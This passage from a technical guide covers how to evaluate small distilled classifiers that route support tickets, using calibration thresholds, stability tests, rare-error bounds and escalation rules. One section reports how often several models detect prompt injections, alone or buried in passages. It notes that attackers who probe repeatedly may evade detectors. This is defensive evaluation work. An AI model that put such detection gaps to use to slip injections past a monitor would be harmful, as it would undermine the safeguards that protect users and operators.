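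The rule also gives the same value to tickets at 0.21 and 0.49, and it moves tickets at 0.49 and 0.51 to values 0.6 apart. It doesn't affect thresholds below 0.199, such as 0.02, or above 0.801. Because the code is public, a team that needs the middle of the range can remove the rule and recalibrate on the original values.

### Choosing thresholds on fresh data

A team may set a target for the miss rate, such as 5%, instead of weighting each mistake by its harm. It then lowers the threshold until only 5% of the known positive cases fall below it. The miss rate on those cases is 5% by construction, so it is not evidence of the miss rate on new cases.

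Li measured the difference by choosing thresholds on a random half of the data and testing them on the other half, 500 times for each kind of decision. The median miss rate on the second half stayed near the 5% target, but about half of the splits exceeded it. In tests with 100 to 200 positive cases, the worst 5% of splits had miss rates of at least 10% to 17%, depending on the test. With 800 positive cases, that minimum fell to between 6% and 8%.

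The number of positive cases matters because the threshold depends on the few with the lowest probabilities. If the half used for choosing the threshold contains 50 break-ins, a 5% target allows two misses, so the threshold can be no higher than the third-lowest probability among those break-ins. A different sample of 50 would include other unusual tickets and give a different threshold. Adding more harmless tickets doesn't make this estimate more reliable. Li recommends using several hundred positive cases or setting a deliberately cautious threshold. At a desk where 1% of tickets report break-ins, finding 300 positives means reading about 30,000 random tickets or using records of confirmed break-ins.

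A threshold calculated from costs is less affected by a few odd cases, because the desk fits the two parameters of Platt scaling to all of its labelled tickets. But it relies on the fitted curve being accurate at 0.02, where there are few positives, so it also needs to be tested on tickets not used in the fitting.

A well-tested threshold can go out of date. Suppose a leak of passwords raises the share of break-ins from 1% to 3% of tickets, while the wording of both kinds of ticket stays the same. The odds that any given ticket reports a break-in are now about three times what they were, so a ticket that the student scores at 0.01 has about a 3% chance of reporting one. That chance is above the threshold of 0.02, but the student's score is still below it. The desk can correct this by adding log 3, or about 1.1, to the student's log-odds. To notice the change in time, the desk can compare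 the student's average probability each week with the share of tickets that staff confirm as break-ins, with staff also checking a random sample of the tickets the software ignored.

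## Testing whether decisions stay stable on edge cases

A student can meet its targets on thousands of ordinary tickets and still misjudge a refund request two dollars over the limit, or a message whose meaning depends on the word "not". A random sample will contain too few of these tickets to show how well the student handles them. The desk can test such cases by editing tickets whose right answers it knows and checking how the student's answers change.

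### Changes that should and shouldn't matter

An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not affect the answer. The desk can reorder the options, reword the ticket, add typing errors or an irrelevant detail, or put a second question in the same request. If the answer changes, at least one of the two answers is wrong, and the desk knows this without labelling either ticket.

A contrast test makes a small change that should alter the answer, such as adding a negation or moving a number across a limit. The desk needs both tests, because a student that approved every refund would pass all the invariance tests and fail all the contrast tests.

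Suppose the desk automatically approves refunds of duplicate charges up to $200 and sends every other refund request to a person for review. One starting ticket and seven edits might give these results:

| Edit | What the student receives | Right answer | Student's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "You charged me $180 twice in March. Please refund one payment." | Approve | Approve |
| Option order | The same ticket, with "review" listed first | Approve | Approve |
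| Wording | "My $180 payment for March went through two times. Can I have one back?" | Approve | Approve |
| Typing errors | "You chraged me $180 twcie in March. Plese refund one payment." | Approve | Review |
| Irrelevant detail | The same ticket, plus "Sorry for the late message, we've just moved house." | Approve | Approve |
| Second question | The same ticket, with "Is the customer angry?" in the same request | Approve | Approve |
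| Negation | "You didn't charge me twice in March, but I'd like the $180 back." | Review | Approve |
| Number | "You charged me $220 twice in March. Please refund one payment." | Review | Approve |

The student is right on five of the eight versions. The desk also scores by pairs, comparing each edited version with the original and counting a pair only if both answers are right. The student passes four of the five invariance pairs and neither of the contrast pairs. It seems to approve anything that resembles a double charge, which the score of five out of eight doesn't show. If the number test keeps failing, the desk should move the $200 limit into code.

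Pair scores can differ a good deal from ordinary accuracy. If the student is right on a share $a$ of the originals and $a'$ of the edited tickets, the share of pairs $P$ with both right satisfies

$$a + a' - 1 \;\le\; P \;\le\; \min(a, a')$$

With 90% accuracy on both, *P* can be from 80% to 90%. The range is wider at lower accuracies. On contrast pairs with two possible answers, a student that ignores the edit gets half the tickets right but none of the pairs, while random guessing would get a quarter of the pairs right.

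The desk should score the action its software would take at the real threshold. If a typo lowers the estimated probability of a hacked account from 0.03 to 0.01, the more likely answer is still "no", but with a threshold of 0.02 the security team no longer gets an alert.

### Making edits that test the right thing

An edit can accidentally change the right answer. To guard against this in OpenDecisions, Geuter and colleagues had three language models check the questions that language models had written, and they dropped both questions in a pair if either failed. OpenDecisions includes 160 questions on negation, 120 on option order and 110 on other small changes. At the desk, a colleague who hasn't seen the original ticket can check an edit by labeling the edited version.

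The edited text should also be something the student could plausibly receive. In his study of software agents, Li presented harmless search queries, such as "Unemployment young people Europe", as the output of a tool such as an email reader. Jev's rate of false alarms about hidden attacks rose from 4.2% to 12.5%, and that of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a language model used for comparison, rose from 3.3% to 25.0%. Li then repeated the test with 120 passages from forums, financial sites and Wikipedia, which tools do return. Neither model raised a false alarm, whether the passages were presented as users' messages or as tool outputs. The first test had mostly measured how odd a search query looks inside an email, so it was not a good reason to set different thresholds for the two.

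Fifty starting tickets with seven edits each give 350 pairs. The desk should report the results separately for each edit, because an average can hide complete failure on one of them. In *Beyond Fluent Generation*, Shahriar and Mastoi (2026) asked Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model with no extra training, to write calls to five software tools. It got 75% right overall, with 100% on three of the tools and 0% on the weather tool. The weather failures came from badly formatted text, which a decision model cannot produce, but a student could still fail every negation test and have a similar average.

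### Right once and right every time

The desk can also require the model to get every version of a ticket right, which is stricter than scoring pairs. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to large language models, using 544 text and image prompts that people find easy, arranged in families of four closely related variants. The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family.

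Independent errors alone would cause part of that drop. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get four answers in a row right only $0.97^4 \approx 88.5\%$ of the time. The figures don't apply directly to a ticket router, since 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Across all 18 models, the share of families a model got right in at least one attempt exceeded the share it got right in every attempt by 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

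Repeating the same request to a student model reveals almost nothing about its stability, because a decision model doesn't pick words at random. When Li reran 420 cases, Laya changed none of its decisions and Jev changed one. A desk therefore has to vary the ticket to find out whether the answer is stable.

### What changed Laya's and Jev's answers

Li's study covers 11 decisions that the software around an agent has to make, such as which tool to call or whether a text contains personal data. It draws on 18 public sources for 7,283 ordinary cases and adds 6,640 variants for testing stability. Laya and Jev received the same text. Jev was more accurate than Laya on nine of the 11 decisions, by 10.8 to 46.0 points, and about as accurate on the other two.

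Across 1,000 cases, reversing the order of the options changed 30.3% of Laya's answers and 1.8% of Jev's. When there were 60 to 77 options, 53% of Laya's answers changed. One task was to decide whether a cheap language model could handle a request or a stronger one was needed. Laya chose "cheap" for 58.5% of requests in the original order and 82.3% in the reversed order, although the correct share was 50% in both.

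Always listing the options in the same order would make Laya's answers repeatable but would not remove its position bias. A team can reduce this bias by asking with the options in several orders and averaging each option's probability, though this requires extra forward passes.

Laya also did badly with long lists of options. When the right tool appeared among randomly chosen ones, its accuracy fell from 100% with two tools to 53.8% with 50. When the other 49 tools resembled the right one, it fell to 31.3%. Li found the likely reason in Laya's published code, which gives all the options together a budget of 192 tokens. With *K* options, each one keeps at most

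$$\max\left(4,\ \frac{192-16}{K}\right)$$

tokens. That is 88 tokens for two options and about 17 for ten. For 50 options the division gives 3.5, so the minimum of four applies. Four tokens may cover only part of a tool's name, and similar tools often start with the same words, so the network may never see the text that distinguishes them.

Jev's accuracy also fell when the tools were similar, from 99.5% to 84.5% averaged over all list lengths, but mostly because some test cases had more than one suitable tool. According to a language model check, this was true of about a fifth of the cases. On the cases with only one suitable tool, Jev scored 98.9% and Laya 61.6%.

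Wording affected both models. For six of the decisions, Li tried four versions of the instructions on two samples of cases. Accuracy on a given decision varied by 5 to 15 points over the eight runs. The first version of the study tested only one rewording and estimated its effect at about 2 points. Wording probably doesn't explain the whole range, because each run seems to have used only about 100 cases per decision. At 80% accuracy, two samples of that size would typically differ by four or five points by chance. The models' ranking was steadier than their scores. Jev was ahead in all eight runs on four of the six decisions.

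The support desk can avoid some of these problems by using a student with a classification head, which receives only the ticket and so has no option list to reorder or cut short. A student that uses option letters does have a list, so it needs the order test. For both kinds of student, the instructions stay the same after training, so only the customers' wording varies.

### Which weaknesses shrink with size

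Laya and Jev differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of size. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* applies the same tests to five open general decision models, ranging from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Two are Tev1 models from the same series, and two are Clef models from Cloudflare.

One test uses 300 invented notes about emergency patients. Each note contains one or two clinical signs that determine whether the patient needs immediate, urgent or non-urgent care, along with neutral details. A third of the notes also include something alarming but medically irrelevant, such as a relative insisting that the patient go first. Tev1-0.8B chose the right level of urgency for 63.7% of the notes, mostly because it rated urgent patients as immediate. The four larger models scored between 97.3% and 100%.

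There is only weak evidence that the alarming sentences explain the small model's errors. On the notes it got right, words from those sentences influenced the answer less than a random ranking of words would suggest, and the published analysis doesn't cover the notes it got wrong. The notes follow templates, so high scores on them don't show that a model can sort real patients.

In HANS, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. The pairs are designed to expose models that rely on shared words. For example, "The agent who helped the customer left" contains the words "the customer left", but it was the agent who left. Tev1-0.8B's errors were concentrated in pairs where the second sentence appeared word for word inside the first. A ticket saying "I don't think someone hacked my account" presents the same difficulty, because it contains the words "someone hacked my account"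 but doesn't report a hack.

The table compares the models on these and other tests. The typing errors affected a fifth of the longer words in everyday sentence pairs and left negations intact. The last two columns show how often an answer changed when a multiple-choice question and a yes-or-no question were sent in the same request, with the multiple-choice question first.

| Model | Right on HANS (%) | Changed by typing errors (%) | Changed by shuffling options (%) | Choice changed by sharing (%) | Yes/no changed by sharing (%) |
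|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tev1-0.8B | 66.3 | 17 | 11.1 | 5.1 | 22.4 |
| Tev1-4B | 93.3 | 8.3 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Nimble-9B | 89.3 | 5.0 | 0.7 | 11.1 | 4.9 |
| Clef-Flash-9B | 92.3 | 8.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 13.1 |
| Clef-27B | 94.0 | – | – | 0.4 | 16.9 |

Misleading sentences, typing errors and option order affected models with at least 4 billion parameters much less than smaller models. The two Tev1 models give the best comparison of size, since models from different companies also differ in training. Above 4 billion parameters, further gains on misleading sentences and typing errors are small or uneven.

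Measuring only accuracy would have hidden some of the instability. Adding an irrelevant sentence to the everyday pairs changed 10% of Tev1-0.8B's answers but lowered its accuracy by only 2 points, because some of the changes turned wrong answers into right ones. Removing capitals and punctuation from the patient notes changed 9% of the model's answers and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points.

### Questions that share a request

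Sharing a request is the exception to the pattern. It hardly affected Tev1-4B but changed 16.9% of the yes-or-no answers from Clef-27B, the largest model.

This happens because each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the model processes the second question with the first already in context. Sharing changed 22.4% of Tev1-0.8B's answers to the yes-or-no question when that question came second, but only 0.9% when it came first. With Nimble-9B, reversing the order mostly moved the problem from the multiple-choice question to the yes-or-no question.

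Extra length explains little of this, since adding a question about whether the text was in English changed at most 4% of the answers in any of the four models tested. Answers changed mainly when the questions were related, such as a patient's level of urgency and whether that patient needs immediate care. Teams are most likely to bundle related questions like these.

For Tev1-0.8B, the size of the effect is uncertain. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* reports that 22.4% of answers changed on 450 inputs and 11.7% on all 900. It describes the 450 as a subset, so only about four answers would have changed on the other 450. Chance cannot produce a difference that large, and the paper doesn't explain it. For Tev1-4B, the two figures are 0.2% and 0.1%.

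Putting several questions in one request also lowered Tev1-0.8B's accuracy on yes-or-no questions about the everyday pairs, from 92.0% to 82.7%. A team using an open general model can send important questions separately, or put the most important one first. The study did not test Jev. The desk's student model has this problem only if it answers several questions from one prompt.

### Detecting hostile inputs

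Some unusual inputs are deliberate. Both studies measured how well decision models detect prompt injections. Li compared attacks that stood alone with attacks buried in a passage of 60 to 200 words:

| Model | Attacks caught when alone (%) | Attacks caught inside a passage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Laya | 70.8–82.5 | 47.5–50.8 |
| Jev | 88.3–94.2 | 90.8–93.3 |

The ranges cover text from both user messages and tool outputs. Laya's rate on isolated attacks would poorly predict its performance on documents.

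*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* tests models on 125 attacks and 125 harmless messages. Fifty of the harmless messages are technical questions containing words such as "password", "ignore" or "override", so they act as a kind of contrast test for a detector that relies on keywords. At a threshold of 0.5, Tev1-0.8B caught 9.6% of the attacks, Nimble-9B 69.6%, Tev1-4B 70.4%, Clef-Flash-9B 80.0% and Clef-27B 95.2%. As with Jev's injection test, a lower threshold would catch more attacks.

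None of the models with at least 4 billion parameters raised a false alarm on the 125 harmless messages, but a sample that small can't rule out a false-alarm rate of up to 2.9%. All these detection rates were measured on fixed collections of attacks, so an attacker who can send messages repeatedly and see which ones get through may do better.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Edited tickets still resemble the tickets the student was trained on. The company may later add live chat, start selling in another country or launch a product that no old ticket mentions, and the student will return probabilities for those unfamiliar messages too.

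*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) examined how fine-tuned models behave in such cases. It tested four open models that other researchers had trained to grade language models' answers. Three had learned from judgements by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so they were students in the sense used here. Each model did well on test data that resembled its own training data. On its own test, Prometheus, which scores one answer at a time, had a correlation of 0.86 with the reference scores, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4.

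Performance fell sharply when the task changed form. Asked to pick the better of two answers, Prometheus was right 24.6% of the time on another judge model's test set, where GPT-4 scored 84.2%. Scoring each answer separately and comparing the scores raised Prometheus's accuracy to 54.2%, so the unfamiliar format caused much of the failure. On multi-turn conversations, which none of the four judge models had trained on, they scored between 48.7% and 55.2%, compared with 66.9% for GPT-4.

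The judges also favored polished answers. Four test sets paired each correct answer with a wrong one that was more fluent or detailed. The judges scored 16.5% to 46.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4 scored 64.2% to 76.6%.

Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had turned the judges into classifiers for one task. When they trained an ordinary encoder with a classification head on one judge's data, it scored 81.3% on that judge's test, close to the judge's own 82.4%. Instructions had also lost much of their effect. A judge called Auto-J was 87.4% accurate when told to look specifically for toxic content and 87.7% accurate with its usual general instructions. But specific instructions did help when Auto-J compared answers for safety, raising its accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%.

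More recent work suggests that narrow training data causes much of this, and that fine-tuning on varied questions does less damage. Geuter and colleagues trained their Jeff models on questions from dozens of tasks. On a public set of 108 questions with small changes to the input, this training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 77.8% to 98.1%, and the three larger models' scores from at least 97% to 100%. But on TypeSafe AI's published examples, which were also absent from the training data, the 4-billion model fell from 80.7% to 75.1% and the 12-billion model from 84.9% to 80.8%. The two largest models stayed within half a percentage point of their earlier scores.

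General decision models can also follow a rule they have never seen, if they are large enough. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* added arbitrary rules to the question, such as treating any patient whose note contains the word "velvet" as an emergency. Tev1-0.8B followed the rules in 33.7% of cases, while the four larger models followed them in 88.4% to 96.5%.

A student trained only on the desk's tickets is more similar to the judges than to these general models. If it has a classification head and receives no instructions, the desk can't use a prompt to tell it about a new product.

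The desk can estimate how much accuracy will drop on a new product by training a trial version without any tickets from one existing product, then testing it on those tickets. If accuracy falls from 92% to 70%, the desk should expect something similar when the next product launches, and can have people handle the new product's tickets until there are enough to retrain the student. The same trial works for a new language or a new channel, such as chat. The desk should also check the student's probabilities in the trial, because if the student stays just as confident on unfamiliar tickets, the software can't use those probabilities to detect the change.

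## Bounding the rate of rare and costly errors

A student can agree with its teacher on 98% of tickets and still get every report of a hacked account wrong. If these reports make up 1% of traffic, 10,000 tickets contain 100 of them. The student can fail on all 100, disagree with the teacher on another 100 tickets, and still agree on 9,800. If overall agreement is *A* and a class makes up a share π of traffic, the disagreement rate within that class can be as high as

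$$d_{\max} = \min\left(1,\ \frac{1-A}{\pi}\right)$$

A student that agrees with the teacher on 98% of tickets could still disagree on up to 40% of the tickets in a class that makes up 5% of the total. If the class makes up 2% or less, the student could disagree on every ticket in it, so the desk has to test the student specifically on hacked accounts.

In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities*, Chaganti (2026) trained a student model with 0.6 billion parameters to label news articles. Its urgency labels matched the consensus of three other models for 72.4% of articles, compared with 67.7% for its teacher. But always answering "evergreen" would have matched about 74%, and the student gave that answer for most articles. None of the models tested reliably recognised breaking news, which accounted for only 6 of the 93 test articles.

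### Why training on an average allows this

The training loss is an average over tickets, so each class counts in proportion to its size. Suppose 1% of tickets concern hacked accounts, and the student never learns to recognise them, so it gives every ticket a 1% chance of being one. This adds $-\log 0.01 \approx 4.6$ to the loss on each hacked-account ticket and 0.01 on each other ticket, or 0.056 per ticket on average. Learning the class perfectly would therefore lower the average loss by at most 0.056. Reducing the loss on ordinary tickets from 0.30 to 0.24 would lower it slightly more, and a small network may not have the capacity for both improvements.

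The usual remedy is to give rare classes more weight in the loss. Cruz Filho and colleagues multiplied the loss on each harm category's positive examples by the square root of the ratio of negatives to positives, up to a maximum of 12. A category with 1,300 positives among 97,000 prompts, roughly the counts for self-harm in their data, would get a weight of 8.6. When they removed the weights from a small student with about 4 million parameters, its F1 on self-harm fell from 0.573 to 0.196, and the share of all harmful prompts it caught fell from 48.7% to 26.0%. False alarms also fell, from 16.7% to 9.0%, because the student predicted "safe" more often. The test used one training run per version, but the drop is too large to be noise. Like over-sampling, weighting inflates the predicted probabilities of rare classes, so the desk has to recalibrate them.

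### What compressed networks lose

Researchers first measured uneven losses in networks shrunk by methods other than distillation. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, studied pruning, which sets a network's least important weights to zero. They trained a 1,000-class image classifier 30 times at each level of pruning. Removing half the weights lowered average accuracy only from 76.7% to 75.9%, but the accuracy of 170 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average. Removing 90% lowered average accuracy to 72.6% and affected 637 classes. About 50 classes would pass such a test by chance, so the 58 classes affected when the weights were stored at half precision are little evidence of a real effect. The losses were more concentrated than the gains, with a few classes losing disproportionately while the average barely changed.

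Pruning mostly changed the answers for difficult images. The unpruned network was right on only 40% of the images whose usual predicted label changed under heavy pruning. People who examined a sample found that a fifth of the affected images had a wrong or inadequate label, about twice the share among other images, so some of the changed answers involved ambiguous data.

Distillation has a similar but less one-sided effect. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024), in *What's Left After Distillation?*, trained the same small network with and without a teacher. On the 1,000-class images, distillation at a temperature of 5 raised overall accuracy from 68.6% to 69.9% and significantly changed the relative accuracy of 190 classes, some for the better. On a set with 100 classes, it significantly changed 4 to 9 classes at temperatures from 2 to 6, close to the five expected by chance. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli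 and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher's pet*, found that distillation can harm classes with few examples, because the student copies and amplifies the teacher's errors on them.

The evidence on language tasks is thinner. The student in *SHIELD* (2026) finds personal details in clinical notes so that software can remove them. It found 88% of all details but only 55% of locations. None of the large models tested found more than 66% of locations, so compression explains only part of the shortfall. In *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, Wenshuo Wang (2026) proposes that developers report what a student has lost along with its headline score. For a ticket router, the most useful part of that report would be the results for each class.

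### The rule of three

Suppose the student gets all of *n* hacked-account tickets right. If its true error rate on such tickets is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of this clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

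By the rule of three, 300 cases with no misses give an upper bound of 1% on the miss rate. A student that missed 1% of hacked accounts would still pass such a test 4.9% of the time, and one that missed 0.5% would pass 22% of the time. The test therefore supports a claim that the miss rate is below 1%, but not a claim of a lower rate.

The bound rises if the student makes errors:

| Errors found | Upper bound | With 300 cases (%) | Cases needed to show 1 in 10,000 |
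|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 1.0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 1.6 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 2.1 | 63,000 |

These 30,000 cases must all belong to the critical class. If only one ticket in 1,000 does, a random sample needs about 30 million tickets to contain that many. A random sample of 30,000 tickets with no costly errors does show that such errors affect fewer than 1 in 10,000 of all tickets. But it contains only about 30 critical tickets, so the student could still be missing 10% of that class. The 1 in 10,000 figure limits the total number of incidents, while the 10% figure limits the risk to a customer whose account has been hacked, so the desk should decide which it needs.

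When the desk retrains the student to fix an error, any of its answers can change, so the earlier clean cases no longer count in full. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) make the same point about ordinary programs in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. A repair can introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failure gives confidence that it has not.

### Getting more from fewer labels

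The desk can avoid most of the 30 million tickets if it can find members of the critical class without using the student, for example from records of confirmed break-ins. Testing the student on those records estimates its miss rate only for break-ins that somebody noticed, and these break-ins may be easier to recognise than the rest.

Otherwise, the desk can divide its tickets into groups, called strata, and sample more heavily where it expects errors. Say the student ignored 980,000 tickets last quarter and people have time to check 5,000. The desk checks 2,000 of the 20,000 ignored tickets that mention passwords or logins and finds 10 break-ins, which suggests about 100 in that group. It checks 3,000 of the other 960,000 and finds none. By the rule of three, that larger group could still contain up to 960 break-ins.

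If a simple random sample of 5,000 had contained no errors, the ceiling would have been lower, at 588 break-ins overall. But if the 100 were the only ones, there was a 60% chance that the sample would include none of them, in which case the desk would not have learned where the student fails. Stratified sampling is therefore better for locating and counting errors, but the ceiling still depends on how much of the largest group people check.

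Importance weighting extends this to a separate selection chance for each ticket. If $s_i$ is the chance of selecting ticket *i*, and $e_i$ is 1 when the student got it wrong and 0 otherwise, the estimated error rate over *N* tickets is

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{sample}} \frac{e_i}{s_i}$$

Each ticket in the example's larger group had a 1 in 320 chance of selection, so finding one break-in there would have added 320 to the estimated total. These estimates are right on average but can jump when the sample includes a rare error. They also omit errors on tickets that had no chance of selection.

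Researchers use related methods for language models that write text. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many texts and use the model's internal signals to regularly shift sampling towards those that seem to be heading for a failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a tiny probability into a product of larger ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event might be the last of six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance of following from the one before, and a few hundred samples can estimate each stage's probability. A student that returns probabilities doesn't generate text at random, so all the variation has to come from the tickets. The desk would need a program that generates realistic tickets, and the resulting rate would hold only for that program's tickets.

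A larger model can also search for failures, by rereading tickets the student ignored or by writing difficult new ones. This is often the quickest way to find errors, but it doesn't measure the error rate. Twenty failures in 1,000 attempts reflect how well the model searched, and finding none may only mean that it searched badly. Testing the searcher on known break-ins helps a little. If it finds 90% of them and then finds 45 among the ignored tickets, the total might be about 50, though it is probably higher because the break-ins the student missed are probably harder to spot than average. The desk can get a proper estimate by treating the tickets the searcher flags as one stratum and also sampling the rest.

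Near misses are more common than costly errors, so they provide data sooner. A near miss might be a wrongly approved refund that a colleague cancels before the money leaves. The desk can use recorded near misses to estimate how often errors reach the last safeguard and are caught there. To estimate the rate of actual losses, it also has to know how often the safeguard fails, and it will have few cases to learn this from.

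### Cases that count for less than one

The rule of three assumes independent cases. Three hundred tickets made by rewording 30 originals ten times each contain much less information than 300 separate tickets, because a student that gets one version right will probably get the others right too. If each original has *m* versions and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the number of independent cases is roughly

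$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With ρ = 0.5, the 300 tickets count as about 55 independent tickets, and the bound rises from 1% to 5.5%. If all the versions of a ticket always succeed or fail together, they count as 30 and the bound is 10%. The edited tickets used to test stability therefore do little to lower the bound on the error rate. Real tickets can also be correlated, for example when one phishing campaign produces 200 nearly identical complaints.

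Synthetic tickets can also differ from real ones, and generating more of them does not fix this. If a fifth of real break-in reports mention the break-in only in passing and no synthetic one does, the student could get a million synthetic reports right and still miss 20% of the real ones. Littlewood and Strigini say that test cases must be statistically representative of actual use, and that nobody knew how to convert a failure rate measured in one setting into the rate for another. Last year's tickets have the same problem if customers have since started writing through a chat window.

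### Failure rates too low to test

For some targets, no practical amount of testing is enough. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) considers aircraft software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Like the rule of three, its argument starts from the chance of at least one failure in *n* inputs, $1-(1-p)^n$. Flight-control software that handles ten inputs a second processes 360,000 in ten hours, so the failure rate per input has to be below about $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$. Software that just met the target would run for over a million years, on average, before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce that average to 114 years.

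Fixing faults as they appear and projecting the improvement forward doesn't solve the problem. In one program that Butler and Finelli examine, testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini observed diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system, where nearly twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold.

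Littlewood and Strigini also calculate that if an observer knows nothing in advance about the failure rate, *t* hours without a failure give only an even chance of another *t* hours without one. Similarly, 30,000 correct ticket decisions in a row would give about an even chance that the next 30,000 are all correct. A much stronger claim needs other evidence, such as the record of the method that produced the software. They find this evidence weak as well. If a method has succeeded in all *n* earlier projects, then by the same kind of reasoning, its chance of success in the next is $(n+1)/(n+2)$, or 92% after ten successes.

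A ticket router's targets are far less strict than an aircraft's, and Butler and Finelli accept that systems with infrequent inputs are different if they can be tested quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, software that receives one input a day could be tested against even their flight target in 1.3 years. A student that takes a tenth of a second per ticket could process 30 million tickets in about 35 days, but people would need 250,000 hours to check its answers at 30 seconds a ticket.

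Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reach a similar view after two decades of cheaper computing. Simulated testing can now be very extensive, so the doubt is now about whether the test set-up and the answer key are correct. If the key is wrong in 1% of cases, a perfect student will appear to make 300 errors in 30,000, and someone will have to review them all. Nobody will notice the errors that the student shares with the key. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the fixed limits, such as 1 in 10,000, that others have attributed to them. What testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford.

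### Narrow inputs

A student that chooses among four answers may still receive any email a customer might write. Restricting the input to short English messages about one product makes representative tests easier to collect, but the bound is still 3/*n*. The student also needs a filter to keep out other messages, and if the filter is another model, it has its own error rate.

The statistical problem disappears only when there are few enough possible inputs to test them all. A refund decision based on a whole-dollar amount up to $200, an age of 0 to 30 days and two yes-or-no facts has about 25,000 possible inputs. The refund desk could test the student model on every one, but it could also write the rule in code and not use a model.

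Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, accept that testing can't provide strong assurance for a learned model, and put a simple guard around it that engineers can verify for a narrow range of situations. Their example is automatic emergency braking, which uses radar and ordinary control laws and can be verified for situations such as forward collisions on a highway below 80 miles per hour. For the desk, a few lines of code could block any automatic refund above $200, whatever the student returns. This limits the cost of each error but doesn't make errors rarer. The guard covers only the dangers its designers thought of, and it will sometimes block a legitimate refund.

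### Independent checks

Adding a second check may greatly reduce the number of test cases the desk needs, if the two checks err independently. If the student and a checker each miss 1% of break-ins, independence means they both miss only 1 in 10,000. Each 1% figure can be supported by 300 break-ins tested without a miss, so the desk would appear to need only a few hundred cases instead of 30,000.

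The saving depends entirely on independence, and there is evidence against assuming it. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are simply harder than others. If θ is the chance that a model misses a given ticket, two models built separately both miss a random ticket with probability

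$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

Suppose 90% of break-in reports are clear enough that neither model misses them, and each model independently misses a tenth of the rest. Each then misses 1% of all reports, but both miss the same 0.1%, ten times the 0.01% expected if their misses were independent across all reports. Measuring this overlap takes as many cases as testing the pair as a single system, so testing the models separately no longer reduces the number of cases needed.

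The teacher is an especially poor checker because students tend to repeat their teacher's mistakes, as Agarwal and colleagues found with particle sprays. A model from another family should share fewer of the student's mistakes. But Bloomfield and Rushby note that while diverse components usually make a system more reliable, it is hard to show by how much in any particular case.

A check simple enough to be free of faults avoids much of this difficulty. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains how pairing a complex component with one of this kind leads to a simple formula for confidence in the whole. If the complex component fails at a rate of $p_A$, and $p_B$ is the probability that the simple one contains any fault at all, the chance that both fail is at most

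$$p_A \times p_B$$

Whether the simple component is faulty doesn't depend on the ticket, so hard tickets don't cause the overlap in failures that they cause between two models. If the student misses 1% of break-ins and we are 99% confident that the check is faultless, the chance that the student misses a break-in and the check is faulty is 1 in 10,000. The 99% has to come from inspecting or proving the code, which is realistic for a few lines but not for a neural network. A short program can refuse to change a customer's bank details until the customer confirms the change through a second channel. That rule works the same way however the email is worded, whereas no short program can recognise every hacked account from an email.

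## Passing uncertain cases to a larger model or a person

A few lines of code can block a change of bank details, but they can't decide whether an unclear email belongs to billing or technical. Systems usually handle such tickets with a cascade, in which the student answers when its top probability is above a threshold and the software sends the rest to a larger model or a person. This works well if most of the student's errors are among its uncertain answers and the larger model or person gets those cases right.

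### Chow's rule

Chow's rule, from 1970, sets the threshold by comparing costs. Let an error cost 1 and an escalation cost *c*. If the student's top probability $p_{\max}$ is calibrated, answering costs $1-p_{\max}$ on average, so it is cheaper to escalate when

$$p_{\max} < 1-c$$

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule for any number of possible answers. For a yes-or-no question with *c* = 0.2, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) shows that the best policy is to answer "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, answer "no" when it is below 0.2, and escalate in between.

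If a misrouted ticket costs the desk $4 and a review costs $1, *c* is 0.25, and the desk should escalate a ticket when the model's confidence is below 0.75, assuming the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer gets 10% of escalated tickets wrong, the cost of escalating rises to 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35, and the threshold falls to 0.65.

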